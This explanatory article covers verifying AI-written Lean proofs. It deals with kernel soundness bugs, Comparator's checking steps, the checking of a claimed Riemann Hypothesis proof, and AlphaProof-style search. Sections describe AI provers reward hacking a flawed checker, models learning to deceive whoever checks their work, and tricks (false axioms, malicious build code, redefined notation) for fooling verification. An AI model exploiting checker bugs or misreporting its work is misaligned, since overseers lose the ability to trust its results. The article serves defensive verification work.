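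AI can help with that search, as it did for Hulin and Selsam. The kernel is small and a bug fix is normally permanent, so a defender who searches thoroughly may eventually find every bug. An attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. The outcome depends partly on whether the kernel keeps changing, since new code can bring new bugs, and partly on who has the better models. In 2026, a company with some of the strongest models reported what it found.

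Lean's developers have also added checks that would limit the damage from bugs they don't know about. Since version 4.34.0, the kernel has checked each induction principle it generates. The same release limits each number the kernel computes to 128 megabytes, so that a short proof cannot make it evaluate a number many gigabytes long. Breitner's lean-inductive-models instead translates inductive types into simpler constructions and checks those, which avoids some of the most complicated code in the kernel. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the bug in the equality record.

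A proof that the checker has no soundness bugs would be better still. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly so that he could use Lean to prove things about it. He has proved parts of it correct, and the work has exposed one soundness bug. The parts he has yet to verify include nested inductive types, the source of the Collatz bug. Con-leche and con-ron come with proofs that they are sound relative to set theory. The proofs translate Lean's types into sets, as Carneiro's thesis does, and show that the checker accepts only theorems that are true under this translation.

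If a checker accepts everything that Lean's rules allow, proving it sound also proves Lean consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the proof therefore needs an assumption stronger than Lean's own axioms, such as that enough inaccessible cardinals exist. Anyone who accepts the usual argument for Lean's consistency has already accepted such an assumption, and it is probably the least worrying part of the proof.

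The practical assumptions are harder to dismiss. A soundness proof is about a mathematical description of the checker, but the computer runs machine code. Unless the proof extends to that code, someone has to trust the compiler and the runtime. Con-leche is written in Lean, and the memory bug in Lean's runtime could have affected any checker that used it, even if the checker's source code had been proved sound. Con-ron is written in Rust, so it depends on a different compiler. Some program also has to check the soundness proof itself. If that program is Lean's kernel, a bug there could let a faulty soundness proof through, but only if the proof exploited the bug, by accident or by design.

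Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped write, goes further. Kumar and colleagues proved it sound down to the machine code, so users still have to trust only the hardware and the assumptions about set theory. Doing the same for Lean would be considerably harder, because HOL Light's logic is much simpler than Lean's.

### Training a model against a flawed checker

Many AI systems that write proofs learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward usually comes from the proof checker. GasStationManager (May 2025) argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion in the Lean community's chat, that this gives models an incentive to break the checker. If a model does so, the people running the training see only a higher score.

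Even a bug that is very rarely exploited matters when training includes millions of attempts. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a bug, and a training run includes ten million attempts. About ten exploits will earn a reward, and the chance that none occurs is less than 1 in 20,000. Each rewarded exploit makes similar attempts more likely, so the rate can rise above one in a million.

The exploit in the case of DeepSeek's prover did not involve the kernel. Jason Rute explained that the developers had relied too much on Lean's front end, the part that reads source files. If the front end drops a theorem because of an error, the kernel never receives it, so a report of "no errors found" does not show that the proof exists. The remedy is to confirm that the expected theorem is present, with the expected statement and axioms.

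GasStationManager suggested including some false theorems in the training set as canaries. If the checker accepts a model's proof of one, the checker has a flaw. A variant includes both a theorem and its negation, because accepted proofs of both would also reveal a flaw. But if developers discard the models that "prove" canaries and keep the others, they may select for models that can recognise a canary and cheat elsewhere. Rute objected that a language model might not even try to prove an obviously false statement, so the canaries would have to be statements whose falsehood is hard to see.

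Another suggestion was to have a second model read each proof without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, strong models at the time. Both spotted the unfinished step in DeepSeek's faulty proof, but they also rejected a different proof that Lean had correctly accepted. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but the experiment shows why a second model is more useful for flagging possible errors than for deciding whether a proof is correct.

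Rute was more optimistic about the checker itself. He thought that a small, heavily inspected core, backed by other checkers and eventually by a verified kernel, would leave few bugs to exploit, short of an ingenious attack on the kernel. GasStationManager replied that some users need to trust more than the kernel, for example when they want guarantees about compiled programs. Events in 2026 supported part of each position. The known kernel bugs did require carefully constructed input, as Rute expected, but AI models were able to construct it.

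Nobody has shown publicly that a model learned to exploit one of these kernel bugs during training. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 attribute Selsam's three bugs to adversarial testing, in which people set out to find flaws. A model trained on proofs might find the same flaws without anyone asking it to. It could also learn a more general habit of deceiving whoever checks its work, which would be a problem well beyond mathematics.

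### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal proof have publicly bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a flawed AI-written proof will deceive experts. The specialist who expects this to happen wins if, within a year of the announcement, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it, and at least 48 hours pass before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw can be an exploit of a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement.

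He cites the money going into reinforcement learning on formal proofs and the long record of models cheating when training rewards it. He has a background in computer security, where attacks have exploited even the physics of memory chips, and he doubts that people will catch every bug.

His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean code for a living, agrees that more soundness bugs will turn up and that AI systems will exploit them. They disagree about how long an exploit could stay hidden from people who are looking for it. Experts can examine an exported proof with as many tools as they like without running any of the author's code. Exploits also tend to break when someone handles the proof in an unexpected way. For instance, converting the malformed definition in Kumar's file back into ordinary source code immediately produces an error. The opponent worries most that a model can write 100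 million lines of code and hide a small exploit among them.

The Collatz case gives some support to the opponent. Although the bug report came three days after publication, people who reviewed the file could spot the cheat, and so could Claude. But this was an easy case, because a disproof of a famous conjecture invites suspicion. A flawed proof of something plausible and dull might attract no expert attention, and then it would not count toward the bet. A flaw that nobody found within the year would not count either, so a win for the opponent would be weaker evidence of safety than it might appear.

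## How is a proof from an untrusted author checked in practice?

The kernel checks only that a proof term proves a given formal statement. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI also has to build the files, confirm that they prove the intended theorem, and make sure the author's code has not tampered with the checking. How much of this is worth doing depends on how far the author might go to deceive.

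### From a clean build to a replay

The Lean Language Reference describes four levels of checking. The lowest is a clean build, in which Lean compiles a project without errors or warnings. A clean build means that Lean could interpret the statement and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. This excludes unfinished steps in that proof and honest bugs in tactics. It still assumes that the authors of every imported file were honest and declared no false axioms. These two lines build without a warning:

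```
axiom helper : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
```

The kernel correctly accepts `result` because it follows from `helper`. In a large project, `helper` could be in any of thousands of files.

The next level of checking lists the theorem's axioms, which exposes this trick. The command `#print axioms result` would show `helper`, whereas an acceptable theorem uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. But Lean builds this list from its record of accepted theorems, and the author's code can write to that record. A tactic can use low-level functions to add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, and the list of axioms would then look normal.

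At the third level, a tool called lean4checker replays the proof. When Lean builds a file, it stores the definitions and proofs in a compiled file. Lean4checker reads the compiled files and sends their contents through the kernel again, so an invalid proof that skipped the kernel the first time fails. The replay also catches bugs in how Lean tracks its work, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel. The manual recommends running lean4checker automatically on every change to a project, partly to deter simple attacks.

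A determined author can still get past a replay in two ways. Lean4checker assumes the compiled files are correctly formatted, and Lean loads them straight into memory, so an attacker could craft a file with false memory addresses and interfere with the checker. The replay also doesn't show whether the theorem means what it appears to. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a file could redefine the symbol < to mean ≤. A theorem that reads "5 < 5" would then mean 5 ≤ 5, and its proof would be valid.

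### Building a proof runs its author's code

Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and it runs some of the code in a file while building it. Tactics are programs, for instance, and an author can write new ones. A file can also contain a direct command like this:

```
#eval IO.FS.removeFile "notes.txt"
```

Building a file that contains this line deletes notes.txt from the folder where the build runs, if it exists there. Subtler code could replace the checker with a program that accepts everything, or alter the compiled version of the statement so that the checker looks for a different theorem. Once an attacker has compromised the computer, later checks run on it can't be trusted.

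A careful user builds the proof in a sandbox, which limits what a program can change, and checks it in a separate step. After the build, another program exports the result as a list of definitions, statements and proof terms. The export contains only data, with no instructions for the computer to run, so it can be checked outside the sandbox or on a different computer that has never run any of the author's code.

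A valid export is good evidence even if the build that produced it was thoroughly compromised. An attacker who controlled the build could only substitute another proof, which would have to pass the same checks.

### Comparator

Comparator, the fourth level, combines these steps. In May 2025, Rute called for a tool of this kind that people could feel reasonably safe using for AI-generated proofs, proof bounties and gigantic libraries. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, built Comparator to judge proofs written by language models in the AIMO series of mathematics competitions. The manual recommends it only for high-risk situations, such as competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI".

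The user first writes a trusted file, called the challenge, that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof:

```
import Mathlib

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The author submits a second file, the solution, with the same theorem and a real proof. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the program then goes through these steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox that can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files, and exports the result.
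2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
3. It compares the theorem in the two exports, along with every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list.
5. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through nanoda.

The third step defeats the trick with notation because the challenge file never imports the author's notation, so its "<" keeps the usual meaning. It also defeats an author who writes a harmless-looking theorem but changes a definition it uses. If the solution defined its own `RiemannHypothesis` as 1 = 1, the theorem's text would match the challenge but the definition would not.

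The check still relies on some assumptions. The sandbox must be secure, and the recommended command includes a workaround for a known hole in it. The user must not have built the solution beforehand, because that build could have altered the challenge. Comparator's own code must be correct, Lean's logic must be consistent, and at least one of the checkers must have no bug that the proof exploits. Finally, the challenge must state the theorem the user has in mind.

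Comparator gives weaker guarantees when the author has to supply part of the statement. Suppose a user wants an AI to prove or disprove the Riemann Hypothesis. The challenge could leave a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` blank and ask for a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when `ChallengeSolution` does. The user hopes the AI will fill in "true" or "false", but it could fill in the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove only that the hypothesis holds exactly when it holds. Comparator would accept this answer, so Lean's developers say that someone or something else must always review such solutions.

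### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean project, especially one written by an AI, before treating its theorem as proved. He explains the first two at length on Xena, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises all four:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
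3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Answering the first question takes a person who can read Lean. Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ is never cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would find this mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement true but much easier to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof.

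Sometimes the formal statement is correct but belongs to a different theorem. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the OpenAI results released with Lean code, roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who had heard only that the paper was "checked in Lean" could easily misunderstand what was checked.

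Answering the second question requires a powerful computer for the largest projects. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines of code in a sandbox on his own computer, which soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

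### The Riemann Hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code, which had no comments. A person could not check the proof by reading it, and its author was partly an AI, so it was a good test of the whole procedure.

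The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for some values of s is the infinite sum

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...
```

Here s is a complex number. The sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function's zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below a given size stays very close to its predicted value.

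Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis, called `RiemannHypothesis`. With its conditions in a different order, it amounts to this:

```
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line takes any complex number s except 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean requires one anyway. The second excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6, …, which correspond to n = 0, 1, 2, …. The third is the claim that any remaining s where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement.

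Buzzard's first question was unusually easy to answer for Alpöge's theorem, because it used Mathlib's definition and nobody had to judge a new definition from the proof's author. For other theorems, the statement alone can take thousands of lines.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did much of the checking for the other three questions. He published his results as they came in, and these are the main ones from 20 November, the day of the release, as Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave them at 22:05 UTC:

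| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Build of all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones | Not given |
| Replay of every compiled file through Lean's kernel | All accepted | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda on the full export | Accepted | 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the full export | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
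| con-leche's comparison with the challenge | All five statements matched | Finished at 21:19 UTC |
| lean4lean on every compiled file | All accepted | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |
| Lean's kernel on the full export | No verdict yet | Still running on a single thread |
| Full Comparator run | Statements and axioms passed, no verdict from the kernels | Still running |

Lean4lean reached its default step limit in five of the files, all of which required long calculations. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they did not support one of its inductive types. A newer version of con-leche supported the type and accepted the proof.

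Sutherland also compared the project's copy of Mathlib with the official one. All 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched byte for byte, as did 378 files from the other libraries that Mathlib uses. This rules out a doctored Mathlib in which, for example, `riemannZeta` was defined as a simpler function. The challenge, which contains the five statements and imports only Mathlib, matched a copy that someone else had built and published.

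The export is 61.6 gigabytes and contains about 1.47 million definitions and theorems. Sutherland posted it for anyone to download, with instructions for running Comparator on the two exports directly. Someone who follows the instructions doesn't have to build Alpöge's code, so they don't need to trust a sandbox. The fastest check, with con-leche, takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

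The downloads also matter because a checker's output is only as trustworthy as whoever runs the checker and reports the result. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so a system related to the proof's untrusted co-author helped report whether the proof was valid. Nothing suggests that it misreported anything, but the simplest remedy is for other people to run the checker as well.

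On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement in which they answered yes to each of Buzzard's four questions. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Comparator and con-leche had both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers had accepted the exported proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

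Agreement among dozens of builds does not rule out malicious code, because such code could have had the same effect on every machine that ran it. A build in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, is better evidence. Maier reports that volunteers later rebuilt the project in such a sandbox and got the same export.

### The unfinished runs

The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Sutherland's log showed the kernel's run still going the evening before. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report based on a 22 November update to the log, lists both that run and the full Comparator run as still going. Maier gives the same status for that morning and adds that Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. None of these accounts reports how the two runs ended.

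Someone else may have completed a run with the official kernel before the joint statement appeared. Or the communities may have meant the replay of the compiled files, which the official kernel had finished on the first day. In that case they were slightly wrong to say that all their checks ran on an inert export.

The delay itself is not suspicious, because Lean's kernel uses only one thread. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, which is up to 37 hours of work for a single thread, so a run that started on the evening of 20 November could easily have continued into 22 November or beyond.

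Sutherland built the project with Lean 4.33.1, which came out before the September release that fixed the three soundness bugs found by Daniel Selsam. The replay of the compiled files would have used the same version, and Sutherland's copy of lean4lean was built with it too, so a proof that exploited one of those bugs might have passed both checks. The unfinished Comparator run used Lean 4.36.0, in which the bugs are fixed, so its verdict would have helped rule this out.

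Other checks cover most of this gap. Con-leche, which comes with a soundness proof, was also built with Lean 4.36.0. Nanoda is written in Rust, so the memory bug in Lean's runtime could not affect it, and it had already caught exploits of the faulty equality record. A single file containing a false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have had to pass con-leche, Nanoda, the older official kernel and lean4lean.

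Maier also mentions that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and that the combined proof passed a full Comparator run. This bears on the missing verdict because such a run normally replays everything the theorem depends on, so it should have included the proof of the hypothesis itself. However, Maier does not give the run's settings, and his account is second-hand.

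Some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip the usual checks in Lean's front end and rely on the kernel alone. This is legitimate, since the kernel is supposed to be sufficient. But the elaborator sometimes catches malformed input that a faulty kernel would accept, and it would have done so in the Collatz case if the input had been ordinary source code. Skipping these checks makes the proof depend more on the kernel, so it is more useful to check it with several kernels. According to Maier, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero". This seems reasonable even without the last two verdicts, given how many different checkers had accepted the proof.

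### Which hypothesis?

The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function alone. Alpöge's code also proves four further theorems, including the same claim for every Dirichlet L-function. These functions resemble the zeta function but give each term a coefficient that follows a repeating pattern. One of the simplest is

```
L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ...
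```

It helps describe how the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Other Dirichlet L-functions do the same for other divisors.

The joint statement does not mention this version. The evidence for it comes from Sutherland's checks, which covered all five theorems. The evidence for the proof is as strong as for the classical hypothesis, because the same checkers accepted the same export. There is less evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. Con-leche confirmed that it matches the theorem in the challenge, and the challenge imports only Mathlib, but the communities have not vouched for that statement as they have for Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`.

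Mathematicians often call the Dirichlet version the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but some use that name for much larger families of functions. Sutherland specifies that he means only Dirichlet L-functions. In a note quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge similarly separates the generalized hypothesis, which he claims to have proved, from the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which he says he expects to prove with more time. The extended hypothesis usually concerns the zeta functions of other number systems, and the Lean code contains no proof of it.

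## How do AI systems find proofs that a checker accepts?

The next step in a proof can apply any theorem in the library, introduce any intermediate claim or substitute any expression, so the options are unlimited. AI systems deal with this in two main ways. Some build the proof one tactic at a time, with a neural network guiding the search, much as a chess program searches possible moves. Others use a large language model that reasons about the problem in ordinary language and then writes a whole proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches tactic by tactic, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and later systems have kept many of its ideas.

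### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced the system, and *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* followed in *Nature* in November 2025. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the *Nature* paper, the network has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes the current goal and the available hypotheses as input and outputs a list of possible tactics, each with a probability, along with an estimate of how far the proof is from complete. Lean then runs a tactic and returns the goals that remain, or an error if the tactic doesn't apply.

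A small example shows how the search works. The theorem is that if p or q is true, then q or p is true. Here is a finished proof, in which `∨` means "or":

```
theorem flip_or (p q : Prop) : p ∨ q → q ∨ p := by
  intro h
  cases h with
  | inl hp => right; exact hp
  | inr hq => left; exact hq
```

The first tactic, `intro h`, turns "p or q" into a hypothesis, which leaves the goal "q or p". Three tactics now look reasonable:

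- `left` sets out to prove the left half of the goal, q.
- `right` sets out to prove the right half, p.
- `cases h` splits the proof into one case where p is true and another where q is true.

Lean accepts `left`, `right` and `cases h`, but `left` and `right` are dead ends at this point, because "p or q" alone implies neither q nor p. After `cases h`, each case takes two more tactics. If p is true, `right` selects p as the goal and `exact hp` proves it from the hypothesis.

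The search needs only one of the three tactics to work, but it must prove both cases that `cases h` creates. AlphaProof's search tree therefore has "or" branches for alternative tactics and "and" branches for the subgoals that a single tactic creates.

Each tactic costs one point, as Boulay, Moulin and Chai, in *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of class slides, explain. When a tactic creates several subgoals, the search passes back the value of the hardest one, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system. Together, these two rules give the value V of a goal that the search can prove:

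```
V(goal) = max over tactics of ( −1 + min over subgoals of V(subgoal) )
```

If a tactic leaves no subgoals, the second term is zero. In the example, `exact hp` has a value of −1, so each case has a value of −2, the goal before `cases h` has −3, and the whole theorem has −4. The proof contains six tactics, but the formula counts only the longest branch. Lean's library already has this theorem as `Or.symm`, so the single tactic `exact Or.symm` would also prove it, and this shorter proof scores higher, at −1.

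The true values are unknown at the start, so the search estimates them by repeating three steps. It follows promising tactics down the tree to an unexplored goal, runs the network there, and uses the result to update the estimates on the way back up. AlphaZero chooses which tactic to follow by computing a score for each one:

```
score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)
```

Q is the tactic's average value so far, from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (nearly finished). P is the probability the network gave the tactic, n is the number of times the search has followed it, N is the sum of n over all tactics at that goal, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

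Suppose the network gives `left` a probability of 0.5, `right` 0.3 and `cases h` 0.2 for the goal "q or p". Suppose also that c is 1, and that the search has followed `left` twice and `right` once and correctly estimated Q as 0 for both. If an untried tactic also starts with Q = 0, the scores are 0.29 for `left`, 0.26 for `right` and 0.35 for `cases h`. The search therefore tries `cases h` next, even though the network gave it the lowest probability.

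### Training on proofs and disproofs

People have written far fewer formal proofs than a network needs for training. DeepMind therefore used a version of its Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, including variations in wording and logic.

Many of the translations are wrong, but they can still be useful for training because a mistranslated problem is a precise mathematical statement that the system can practice on. Some of the statements are false, so AlphaProof also tries to prove their negations, and a verified disproof counts as a success. If it looked only for proofs, it would waste effort on the false statements and learn nothing from them.

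After each success, training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics that worked. The stronger network can then solve harder problems, whose proofs provide more training material. This works only if the system can solve some of the problems it is given, since a system that fails every attempt gets no rewards to learn from. DeepMind therefore used problems of widely varying difficulty, and AlphaProof proved or disproved millions of them in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad.

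A very hard problem can still be out of reach after this training. AlphaProof then generates variations of the problem, which could include special cases or weaker versions, and trains on them until it can solve the original. The aim is to use what the system learns from each attempt in later ones. Soon after DeepMind's announcement, Rute (2024) guessed in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* that this was a powerful ingredient. He called independent attempts wasteful because no information passes from one to the next. A tree search is somewhat better because its attempts share their opening steps, but what it learns on one branch doesn't help on another.

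Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof in a single attempt. With a thousand independent attempts, its chance of success is about one in a thousand. If practice on easier variations doubles the model's chance per attempt ten times, it has about the same chance with one attempt.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.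 Because Lean checked AlphaProof's three proofs, nobody had to check them for logical errors.

### Whole proofs, outlines and repairs

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly used large language models that reason at length and then write complete proofs. Such a model can work out a strategy before it writes any Lean, whereas a tactic-by-tactic search finds one only through individual steps. Lean still checks the result, and if it rejects the proof, developers can return it to the model with the error messages.

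Long proofs rarely succeed on the first try, so many systems begin with an outline. Here is one for the theorem that n × (n + 1) is always even:

```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h : n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1 := sorry
  cases h with
  | inl h0 => sorry
  | inr h1 => sorry
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides", and `n % 2` is the remainder on dividing n by 2. Lean accepts the outline with a warning, which confirms that the theorem will follow once someone replaces the three placeholders with proofs. The `omega` tactic can fill the first. The other two need short proofs, one for even n and one for odd n.

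Outlines help because Lean can check each part separately. Suppose a proof has ten independent lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem) and a model has a one-in-ten chance of proving each lemma on any attempt. The model would prove all ten in a single attempt about once in ten billion tries. If it can instead keep each lemma as soon as Lean accepts it, it needs about 100 attempts at individual lemmas on average, ten for each.

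DeepSeek used this approach to produce training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025. A general model wrote outlines and a much smaller one filled in the gaps. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, writes whole proofs organised around lemmas and revises them using Lean's feedback and the lemmas it has already proved. Aristotle, from the American company Harmonic, still uses the older method of tree search in Lean, combined with informal plans made of lemmas. ByteDance and Harmonic each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Seed-Prover proved four of ByteDance's five in Lean. The fifth was solved by Seed-Geometry, a separate engine that ByteDance built because Lean lacks support for geometry problems. Aristotle also includes a dedicated geometry solver.

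Errors in a Lean file often have little to do with mathematics. During Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, one file failed with several "Ambiguous term" messages. Claude traced them to the name `Gamma`, which Mathlib uses both for a function of complex numbers and for a family of groups, and planned to fix them by using the full name. Lean reports the line where a check failed, which makes this kind of repair much easier than finding a gap in a prose argument.

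### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company combined outlines, repair and parallel work on a much larger scale. The run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026, and the agents proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other Lean and no mathematics. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

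Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, and that those attempts supplied only about 7 per cent of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. The company then switched to Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build it, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs.

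Each entry in the tree, or "card", holds one statement and eventually its proof. Suppose an agent sees that a theorem T follows from two lemmas, A and B. It can post cards for A and B, then prove T on the assumption that both are true. Other agents can work on A and B at the same time, perhaps splitting them into smaller lemmas. T counts as proved once Lean has accepted its proof and both A and B are proved. The cards work like AlphaProof's "and" branches, except that the agents invent the subgoals. They also give the agents a shared record of what is left to do, which the earlier attempts lacked.

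Dozens of agents worked this way and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511. The agents ran on a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. It produced about six billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models write, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, including reasoning, failed attempts and messages between agents.

An agent could waste hours trying to prove a false lemma, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. They caught several false statements, though not always at the first review. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, and another found a counterexample by computing that case. Neither a false lemma nor a badly chosen intermediate definition could make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks every step and the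 theorem's statement uses only basic arithmetic from Mathlib.

Prove2Me marked the theorem proved after checking each card only against the statements of its children, so it could not by itself rule out problems with the tree as a whole. For example, two cards could each rely on the other, and both proofs could pass without either theorem having been proved. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled every card outside Prove2Me and then built the whole tree as one Lean project. Comparator and nanoda accepted the result, with some small changes to nanoda to make it faster.

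The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, of which about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. That is about six times the length of Mathlib, which de Moura puts at more than 2.2 million lines and 270,000 theorems, though the proof doesn't contain six times as much mathematics. Claude reported in its own assessment of the project that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the source tree, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents proved each card in isolation, so they often proved the same thing again. Building the proof from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine about as powerful as the one Anthropic lent Buzzard.

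De Moura recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Buzzard laughed in April when asked whether AI would help with his five-year project to formalize the theorem. Months later, Claude finished a proof in 11 days. Buzzard's team, however, is writing general, readable mathematics that others can reuse, and its first phase assumes some deep results from before 1990. Claude proved everything down to Lean's axioms, but only in the special cases the theorem needs, and it adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one.

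A smaller experiment suggests that such work doesn't always need a company's resources. Using three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me, Anthropic's researchers had agents formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Other large formalizations

The sphere-packing problem asks how densely identical spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska's work on it in 8 and 24 dimensions helped win her a Fields Medal. In early 2026, the company Math Inc. used its AI agent Gauss to complete Lean versions of both results. Mathematicians had already written a blueprint, arranged the structure and made sure the right concepts were in place, according to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious*. Gauss then did the remaining work for 8 dimensions in days, though the mathematicians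 had expected it to take them months. It completed the more intricate 24-dimensional case soon after.

In November 2026, another company, Axiom, announced that its agents had turned the Stacks Project into about 16 million lines of Lean (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). The Stacks Project is an open text of roughly 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, which Johan de Jong started in 2005. Axiom gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks, and at first one of its Lean experts guided their style.

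That averages about 2,100 lines of Lean per page. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people need to read only one short statement, but a formalized reference work is useful only if its many definitions and theorems all mean what the original text says. A successful build cannot establish that. The company itself made the announcement, and Mehta mentions no outside review of the translations.

In all three cases, the AI formalized a proof or a text that people already had. For the Riemann Hypothesis, however, Levent Alpöge and Claude had to find the proof. Alpöge began serious work on 6 October and reached the generalized version on 16 November, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He directed the research, but he says Claude proposed important ideas for combining existing techniques, some of which he does not fully understand. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm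 Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

| Result | AI system | Lines of Lean | Time | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | Gauss | Not given | Days for 8 dimensions | The blueprint and overall structure |
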